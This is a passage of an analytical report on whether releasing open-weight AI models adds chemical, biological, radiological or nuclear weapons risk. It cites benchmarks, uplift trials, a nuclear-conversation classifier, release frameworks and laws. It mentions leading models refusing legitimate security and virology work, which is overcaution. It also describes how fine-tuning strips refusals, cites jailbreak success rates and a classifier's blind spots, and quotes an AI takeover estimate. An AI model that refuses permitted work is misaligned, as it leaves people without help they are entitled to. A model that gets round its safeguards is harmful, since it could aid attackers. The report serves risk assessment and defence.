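Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with scientifically trained members, tried both biological and chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

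Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult sprayed a toxin at several sites in 1990, but its crude production methods had left the toxin harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood, which killed some pets and birds but injured no people. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concluded that biological weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed.

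Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thought hands-on skill explained much of the difference. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says growing bacteria takes a practised feel, while a trained chemist can "follow the recipe". If he is right, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to chemical weapons than to biological ones, and good written instructions from a model could help more with chemical weapons. But Danzig was talking about trained chemists, who can usually read the literature without a model's help.

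Aum's chemists also struggled. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used insiders' accounts to describe the cult's difficulties with both chemical and biological agents. The cult built a large nerve agent plant that never reached its planned output. It carried out the Tokyo attack in a hurry, with an impure agent, because it expected a police raid.

Getting equipment and keeping the work secret become harder as the planned attack gets bigger. A chemist who wants ten times as much agent needs roughly ten times the ingredients, and governments and suppliers watch for suspicious orders. A model might help a chemist find out why a process fails, but it cannot supply the ingredients or hide a factory.

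Aum is only one group, and NTI, a US organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, points out that there are very few cases to learn from. Brent and McKelvey argue that people overrate tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined individual can do some difficult chemistry alone, but an explosive is not a chemical weapon, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also did it without a language model, which could mean that such people don't need one, or that written information is enough for them and better information would let more of them succeed.

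### A drug-design program turned towards toxicity

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that tested whether AI could invent new chemical agents. The researchers used a small US company's drug-design program, which proposes molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. For a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory, they made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

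Nobody made any of these molecules. A predicted toxicity can be wrong, and a chemist who trusted it would still have to work out how to make the substance, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it, keep it stable and deliver it. Aum Shinrikyo had trouble with several of these steps even with an agent that scientists had known about for decades. A new molecule would probably have made the group's work harder, because it would have had no published method to follow.

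The experiment is still relevant to open models because such a design program has no refusals to remove. Urbina and colleagues noted that similar software was already freely available, so publishing another program would add little risk unless it predicted toxicity much better than the existing ones.

### Chemistry tests of open-weight models

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published the broadest comparison of open and closed language models on hazardous chemistry in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested 18 models, some in two modes, which gave 21 sets of results. The table shows some of these results. The knowledge test uses 408 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for chemical weapons knowledge. One refusal test consists of plainly dangerous questions, and the other consists of longer scenarios, some with a disguised purpose.

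| Model | Weights | Knowledge score | Refused plain questions | Refused scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 78.9% | 18.5% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 77.2% | 3.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Open | 64.5% | 1.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 53.2% | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 79.4% | 4.2% | 75.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 75.3% | 29.5% | 93.9% |
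| o4-mini | Closed | 71.8% | 45.4% | 83.8% |

By mid-2025 the best open models scored about as well as the closed ones on this test of hazardous chemistry. All 18 models scored above the human experts' 43.3%, but that figure came from only two experts, who could not look anything up. The laboratory also points out that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of the questions in the wider test correctly, although earlier trials had found that various models gave people no significant uplift. On two other tests, of chemical safety and toxicity prediction, the best scores were 47.7% and 62.9%, well below the 80% that the laboratory provisionally set as expert level.

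The laboratory's results only partly support its conclusion that models have weaker safeguards in chemistry than in biology. On the plain questions, every model refused less often in chemistry than in biology, but on the longer scenarios, 18 of the 21 sets of results show more refusals in chemistry. Many of the plain chemistry questions may have looked like ordinary chemistry, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than a third of them.

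The laboratory also combined knowledge and refusals into a single safety score, which is a poor way to judge an open model because its refusals can be removed. The score averages three error rates on knowledge tests and two refusal rates, and anything below 51.3% counts as a warning. Llama 3.1 8B scores 68%, but it would score 33% if someone removed its refusals and its knowledge stayed the same.

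These results are well over a year old. The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), still lists chemical risk but reports new results only for five other areas. The laboratory tested newer open models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, for risks such as hacking and deception, but not for chemical risk.

### Chemical trials with people

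A few controlled trials have included chemical weapons. Meta's small trial of Llama 3, which covered chemical and biological attacks, found no significant uplift. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts on a mix of CBRN subjects, again without significant uplift. Neither trial provides much evidence about chemistry in particular.

The chemical part of Gupta and colleagues' own trial was much larger, with 137 people. The model improved some operational measures, which cover things like avoiding the police, but did not clearly improve the technical quality of the plans, even though experts often rated its instructions as equal to an expert's. Perhaps participants could already find the chemistry with a search engine, or they could not make use of better instructions. A person with more training might have benefited from the model in the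 second case but not in the first.

No one appears to have published a chemical equivalent of Active Site's laboratory trial, so there is no direct evidence on whether a model helps people with the practical work.

DeepSeek's open models are already available, so another open model with similar knowledge would probably not give chemical attackers much more help. A much better one might help someone with training. Controls on the ingredients work equally well whether an attacker uses an open or a closed model.

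### Nuclear weapons

A non-state group has no industrial programme to make fissile material, so it would have to steal some or buy stolen material. Aum Shinrikyo also wanted a nuclear weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) describes the cult's attempts as a complex engineering project. The cult had enough skill and money to produce nerve agent but never came close to building a nuclear weapon.

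The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, held workshops on the subject in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. Nuclear sites protect this material with several independent layers of physical and computer security.

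The experts at the workshops worried most about theft of nuclear material and sabotage of a nuclear facility. AI might help with either by piecing together scattered public information about a site, refining a plan or writing convincing messages to deceive staff. None of these abilities is specifically nuclear. The Frontier Model Forum says nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself is hard to identify, and suggests focusing more on the security of facilities and materials than on what models can do.

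That conclusion is convenient for AI companies because it leaves most of the work to others. But VCDNP reached a similar view, predicting that the nuclear security community would bear a disproportionate share of the responsibility for reducing the risks.

The nuclear scenario in Gupta and colleagues' trial also tested acquisition, with participants playing a smuggler who had $75,000 to obtain fissile material and take it across a border. The model gave them no meaningful uplift. The trial did not test whether a model could help anyone design a weapon. Private companies would find that difficult to test because much of the information they would need for comparison is secret.

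A state that already has an enrichment programme or a supply of fissile material may be short of engineering knowledge, and a good model could save its specialists time. Open weights might suit such a state well, because it could run the model on its own secure computers without revealing its questions to a foreign company. No one has published a measurement of how much such a model would help.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

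Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, to build a safeguard against nuclear misuse. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.

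Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company tested it on invented prompts, so that it did not have to share users' conversations and the agency did not have to share secrets. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

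Those three percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if there were 300 in total. With so few, the true rate of false alarms could be nearly 4%. Even a much lower rate would matter in real use, where worrying conversations are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 nuclear conversations are worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 100 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

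The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic has offered to share its approach with other developers. Like other system-level safeguards, though, the classifier does not come with a downloaded model.

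Losing the classifier may not increase the risk from non-state groups much, because it is meant to detect conversations about developing weapons, and information is not these groups' main barrier. It might miss a request to collect public facts about a power station, which could look like ordinary research. The classifier is probably more useful against a state, or against someone who already has access to nuclear material.

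### Radiological weapons

Hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources, so many more sites hold them than hold fissile material, and these sites often have less protection. Governments reduce the danger by licensing owners, keeping registers of sources, improving security, and encouraging users to switch to equipment that does not need a radioactive source.

A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how much depends on these controls. Scavengers took an abandoned radioactive medical source and opened it without knowing what it was. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities examined more than 100,000. The scavengers had no expert knowledge and meant no harm, so the accident did not depend on access to technical information. The small number of deaths suggests that a radiological attack would probably cause much more fear and disruption than loss of life.

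Nevertheless, the only clear uplift in Gupta and colleagues' trial was in the radiological scenario. It was greatest on technical measures when people used the model to write a plan from scratch. The researchers do not know why and made finding out a high priority. One possible reason is that the radiological plan had only four stages, compared with five for chemical and biological attacks, so less could go wrong.

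Premise 1 may therefore hold for radiological weapons even if premise 2 does not. The judges scored each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so a plan could gain points for its later stages even if its author would never have obtained a radioactive source.

The judges also rated whole plans and gave those written with the model's help an average 23% chance of delivering the weapon. Only 7% of real radiological plots had reached that stage. The model might explain some of the difference, but judges can also overrate a plan that nobody will try to carry out.

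This was a single trial with 120 people in the radiological scenario and one unnamed model, and no one seems to have repeated it with an open-weight model. Industry work is at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* covers radiological as well as nuclear threats, but its January 2026 update was mainly about nuclear material and facilities. If other trials confirm the result, Amazon's repair would not work for a model with public weights, but securing radioactive sources would protect against people using either open or closed models.

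### Whether one CBRN threshold makes sense

Most of the evidence in this field covers biological weapons. The evidence on chemical weapons comes from knowledge tests, including tests of open models, and one large planning trial. The evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons comes mainly from that trial, whose nuclear part covered only smuggling.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most companies' safety frameworks cover CBRN threats but define their thresholds differently. Amazon and Google DeepMind include all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical abilities together and treats nuclear and radiological ones as a subject for further research. Similarly, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes predictions about cyber, biological and chemical attacks but not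 radiological or nuclear ones.

A reasonable argument for considering the four types of weapon together is that attackers can switch between them. Aum Shinrikyo turned to chemical weapons after its biological ones failed. A developer that blocked only biological questions might push some attackers towards chemistry, so it needs to watch all four.

Developers can monitor all four types of weapon without combining the results into a single score, which can hide a problem. Suppose a developer averages its results for the four types and treats a gain of 10 points as dangerous. A model that gives a 12-point gain for one type and none for the others would average only 3 points and pass. Gupta and colleagues found this kind of uneven result and concluded that developers must evaluate each domain independently.

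The harm from the same uplift also depends on the type of weapon. If a model had raised the share of plots that caused 100 or more casualties by one percentage point, the past plots in the table would have produced about four more such attacks with chemicals, one with biological agents and 0.4 with radioactive material. But the one biological attack could have started a pandemic, which would probably have caused more harm than all the other attacks.

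Separate thresholds can go wrong too. Gupta and colleagues set one of their thresholds at the share of past plots in which attackers had managed to use the weapon, which was 55% for chemical plots and 7% for radiological ones. A plan with a 23% chance of delivery is therefore over the radiological threshold but well under the chemical one. This rule is strictest about the weapons that attackers have found hardest to use, whether or not those weapons would do the most damage. A threshold based on expected harm would be harder to calculate, but it would better reflect what people are worried about.

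An expected-harm threshold would also raise the question of why the category should be limited to CBRN. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional terrorist attacks as about as important as CBRN attacks. Bombs and guns have killed far more people in terrorist attacks than radiological weapons have. The best reason for a special category is that a much larger catastrophe is possible. This reason applies strongly to biological and nuclear weapons, less to chemical ones, and hardly at all to radiological ones.

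## Deciding whether to release the weights

Premise 6 is that the added harm of publishing a model's weights outweighs the benefits of openness. This is probably false for a model no more capable than those people can already download, because releasing it adds little risk. It is most plausible for a model far ahead of every existing open one in biology. Developers publish little that outsiders could use to recognize when they have built such a model. In the second half of 2026, most of the precautions they announced before releasing weights were against hacking.

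### Why the decision is unusual

A developer that discovers a danger in its closed model can add filters or withdraw the model, but it can do neither after an open release. *GLM-5.3*, the page for Z.AI's model on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists 410,074 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

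Developers can't withdraw a model once they have released its weights, which can increase the expected harm. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model would cause 100 deaths a year, and that the developer would find out after six months. It could then withdraw a closed model, so the expected toll is 5% of 50 deaths, or 2.5. If the model is open and the harm lasts five years, until better defences arrive, the expected toll is 25 deaths, ten times as many. But the release would account for only 2.5 of those deaths if a rival would have published an equally capable open model after six months anyway.

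The developer also has to judge what other people could turn the model into, which is why OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm before releasing it. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of people who might do this. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's. A developer can refuse some of these people access to a closed service, but releasing the weights gives all of them access.

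### A lower threshold for open models

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 concludes from this that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Suppose a developer thinks a model could seriously help an attacker once it scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer might still sell access to a closed model that scores 65%, because filters and account checks would stop most attackers from using that ability. But it might have to withhold the weights of a model that scores only 55%, because a skilled team could raise the score to 60% and share the modified model.

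Tse and colleagues set the threshold by weighing together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can absorb the harm. A model that is acceptable in a world with good defences could therefore be unacceptable in one without them.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express a similar idea as a formula:

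expected harm under a given kind of release = s × expected harm through a public service

The multiplier s is 1 for a service open to the public and less than 1 for one limited to trusted customers. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards. If s were 3 for open weights and a society would tolerate 300 expected deaths a year, a developer could release the weights only if offering the same model as a public service would cause fewer than 100 expected deaths a year. Anterola and colleagues applied the method to hacking, using their own illustrative values for s. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

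Tse and colleagues don't give a number either. They ask for a holistic judgement, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model. Developers could also count the same risk twice. Testing a version fine-tuned for harm already measures some of what the lower threshold is meant to allow for, so a developer that has done this needs a smaller margin than one that tested only the original model. It still needs some margin because fine-tuning methods may improve after the release and more people will have access.

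For weapons risk, it is more useful to compare a new open model with the best existing open model than with the best closed ones. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This part of the framework is harder to defend, because a model well below the best closed ones may still be much better than anything attackers can currently run without safeguards.

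The framework then sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, because even a maliciously modified version would pose an acceptable risk. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, for instance through the developer's own service or to approved researchers. A developer should suspend release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after its release, only hosting sites and the rest of society can still take measures against the risk.

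Limiting downloads to approved researchers preserves some of the benefits of openness, but it fails if any researcher shares the weights. Meta tried this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights publicly.

### What developers did in 2026

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a simple example of a release justified by marginal risk. Meta compared Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion weights, with three larger open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Meta. The chemical and biological tests, nearly all of them about biology, included the Virology Capabilities Test and private tests of laboratory knowledge. Code World Model consistently did no better than the other models, and Meta concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe.

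Meta didn't try fine-tuning the model for harm, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But such a user could download a copy that an expert had modified. The conclusion is probably still right. The models seldom refused the questions, so removing refusals would hardly have changed the scores, and an attacker who could fine-tune a model would have little reason to start with the smallest of the four.

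Z.AI's decision about GLM-5.3 was harder, since the model was an advance on earlier open ones. The company announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, giving only selected security partners access to it in controlled settings at first. The weights have been public since 28 August, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. (Concordia AI is Z.AI's partner on the framework, so Wagner is not a neutral judge.)

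The delay seems to have done little for the model's own safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor. Still, fine-tuning would have removed even much better refusals.

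Delaying the release of the weights can give defenders a head start. Z.AI said its models had found 2,436 security flaws in 269 open-source projects, and maintainers could start fixing them before attackers had the weights. A two-week delay would help much less against biological threats, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. A developer that found a serious biological danger would need to delay the release much longer or not release the weights at all.

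The page for GLM-5.3 says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". None of the 16 benchmarks it reports tests knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons. GLM-5.3 probably doesn't know much more biology than GLM-5.2, because the two have the same base model. But the extra training made it better at long, complicated tasks, which might also make it better at planning an experiment. Since the model's hacking ability surprised its developer, the developer has good reason to check for other dangerous abilities.

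Three other large open-weight models followed between October and December. Amazon (2026) compared them with GLM-5.3 and several closed models when it launched its own model, Ergo. The table shows the results for software engineering (DeepSWE) and scientific work at a computer (Terminal-Bench Science).

| Model | Weights public since | Software | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 69.5% | 5.7% |
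| Mistral Large 4 | Late October | 59.1% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November | 77.9% | 35.7% |
| Ergo | 1 December | 74.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2% | 67.9% |

If Amazon's benchmark scores indicate weapons-related abilities, Large 4 and Ergo added little to what was already available. Large 4 scored below GLM-5.3 on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and Ergo came out a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on eight.

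Kimi K3.1 Pro's science score, however, is six times that of GLM-5.3. Part of that improvement may have come with Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot developed it, which Amazon left out. The test also doesn't measure knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Even so, a developer relying on marginal risk would need to show that such a large improvement in science did not extend to weapons-related biology.

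Moonshot's public precautions were about hacking rather than CBRN weapons. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before its weights were public. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data for K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so cutting data from the further training could limit what that training added but not remove what K3 had already learned. K3.1 Pro's weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

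The 14 benchmarks that Moonshot AI highlighted at the launch cover coding, science and knowledge work, and Amazon's 12 for Ergo are similar. Neither set includes a test of CBRN knowledge. Companies sometimes run such tests without mentioning them in a launch post, so Moonshot and Amazon may have done so too. Amazon knows how to run them, since its researchers led the largest trial of attack planning.

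### The case for openness

Much of what researchers know about these risks comes from models with public weights. Outsiders could retrain Evo 2 on the missing viruses, and SecureBio could compare gpt-oss with its rivals, because the developers had published the weights. Tse and colleagues add that outside researchers can check a developer's claims about an open model, study its internal workings and attack it with the same tools a real attacker would use. The developer of a closed model can also give researchers this kind of access, but it chooses which researchers get it.

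Open models also help defenders directly. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a recent security breach after safeguards kept it from using leading US models for the work. Biologists face a similar problem when Claude refuses to help them. If the only good models were closed ones that refused to discuss viruses, vaccine researchers would lack a good alternative during an outbreak.

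Releasing the weights also affects who controls the technology. If only a few companies have capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Amazon says its customers want open weights so they can run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. For a country without a leading AI company, an open model may be the only capable one that a foreign firm or government cannot switch off.

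Not all of these benefits require publishing the largest models. In 2025, at least, safety researchers outside the companies seem to have worked mostly with small open models and hardly at all with DeepSeek's biggest ones. A small model is often enough for a hospital that wants to sort records privately. Critics of openness can reasonably ask for more caution with the few largest models while leaving the rest alone.

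An assessment that counts only the added risk of a release should also count only its added benefits, not all the benefits of openness. If people can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, they have most of the privacy, competition and research access that Ergo offers. Ergo mainly adds speed and an American developer. Amazon reports that Ergo finishes a set of software tasks 50% faster than Kimi K3.1 Pro, at about 10% lower cost. Improvements like these help a business much more than they help someone planning an attack, who needs correct advice and can wait a few minutes for it. Releasing a model that only catches up with existing ones is therefore fairly easy to justify. A model that moves well ahead of them brings larger benefits and larger risks.

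### The case for restraint

Open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability, according to an estimate made in mid-2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The estimate is highly uncertain.

Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. The estimate is based on a covid-19 death toll of about 30 million and a judgment that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes a rise of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than covid-19.

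The estimate depends heavily on how many people would try. Sceptics argue that terrorists could already do far more damage with simple methods than they do, which suggests that few of them want to kill as many people as possible. The author agrees that this greatly reduces the risk but thinks a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough. One well-publicised attack might inspire others, as mass shootings seem to. The estimate also assumes that the models help amateurs make a weapon, which no published laboratory trial has shown.

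At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than selling access to the same model would. The author doubts that publishing would add that much.

Even so, the author does not think people worried about AI should campaign against such releases, because the author is much more afraid that AI systems will escape human control. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models let outside researchers work on preventing a takeover and show the public what AI can do. The author thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from weapons. Opposing open models would also mean a hard political fight, because they are popular.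 The author would not campaign for release either, since many people would die for an uncertain benefit.

This argument depends on whether open release makes an AI takeover slightly less likely or slightly more likely, which nobody knows how to measure. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so openness would have to reduce the danger of a takeover by one part in 16,000 to offset a year's 100,000 deaths. An increase of the same size would double the harm, and the author concedes that open models also help outsiders build more powerful AI. For a reader who thinks a takeover is very unlikely, the estimate of 100,000 deaths is an argument for restraint.

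Whatever the result of this calculation, the author advises developers to test their models properly, leave virology out of the training data of open models and support better screening of DNA orders. Campaigners are advised to press companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about the dangers. The author expects open release to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research or spread without human help, and probably once they can help develop new biological weapons.

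### Laws and commitments

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign it must assess four risks, one of which is CBRN weapons.

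The act exempts open-source models from some duties, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators, but not if they carry systemic risk. The largest open models therefore face much the same duties as closed ones. The code's commitment to secure the weights is an exception, because it ends when the developer publishes them.

A threshold based on computing power can miss a model that matters. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. If the processors ran at about 40% of their top speed, that comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, but only if it notices the model.

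The rules can also apply to people who modify a model. According to Tse and colleagues, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. This could cover a biotechnology company that retrains an open model on virology data and publishes the result, but it is unlikely to affect an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but this will not remove copies people have already downloaded.

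The United States has moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. A year later, the Trump administration's AI action plan encouraged developers to publish open models. State laws are stricter in some respects. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

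In September 2026 AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadline does not apply to Amazon, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.AI, the developers of the four open models in the table above, because they are not among the six.

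Congress has worried more about where open models come from. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk, according to The Record. They recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives. These measures may reduce American dependence on Chinese technology, but they would not make weapons harder to build, because an attacker can download a model from either country.

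China's government has encouraged open release while becoming more concerned about its risks. The Wire China reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and in the same speech warned about the advance of AI. In guidance summarised by Tse and colleagues, the country's cybersecurity standards committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, explain the risks to users and list prohibited uses. Such a list may influence companies that build products on a model, but someone planning an attack will ignore it.

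### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

No country can recall an open model, so it is important to make weapons harder to build even for people who already have the model. For biology, the most discussed measure is screening orders at the companies from which laboratories commonly buy custom-made DNA. The company compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

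The invented example from earlier shows why this could matter more than any single release decision. In that example, attackers caused an average of 4,000 deaths per decade, 2,000 of which they would have caused without the model. Withholding the model would prevent only the other 2,000. A screening system that stopped half of all attempts would prevent just as many deaths, and one that stopped 80% would prevent 3,200, because it would also stop people who never used a model.

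Those figures apply only if every attacker has to order DNA and nobody can avoid the check. But someone who can get a pathogen from a laboratory or nature may not need to order any. An attacker could also look for a company that doesn't screen, which is why Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks as a way to make society more resilient. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that AI may also weaken the checks, so screening companies will have to keep improving their methods as open models improve.

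*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a broader plan that RAND published in August 2026. The plan's nine measures aim to limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. One would let only legitimate scientists use the biological datasets that would help an attacker most. This could slow research, as Owens points out, but it would also make it harder to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out of an open model. RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if health services can contain a disease quickly.

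The equivalent defences against the other kinds of weapon are controls on chemical ingredients and physical security for nuclear and radioactive material. Many of these already exist, while the defences against biological attacks are less complete.

Tse and colleagues' reasoning implies that better defences would make it safe to publish more capable models. But people anywhere in the world can download published weights, and an attacker can choose where to buy DNA. Before relying on screening of DNA orders to justify a release, a developer would have to consider the least careful supplier an attacker could use in any country.
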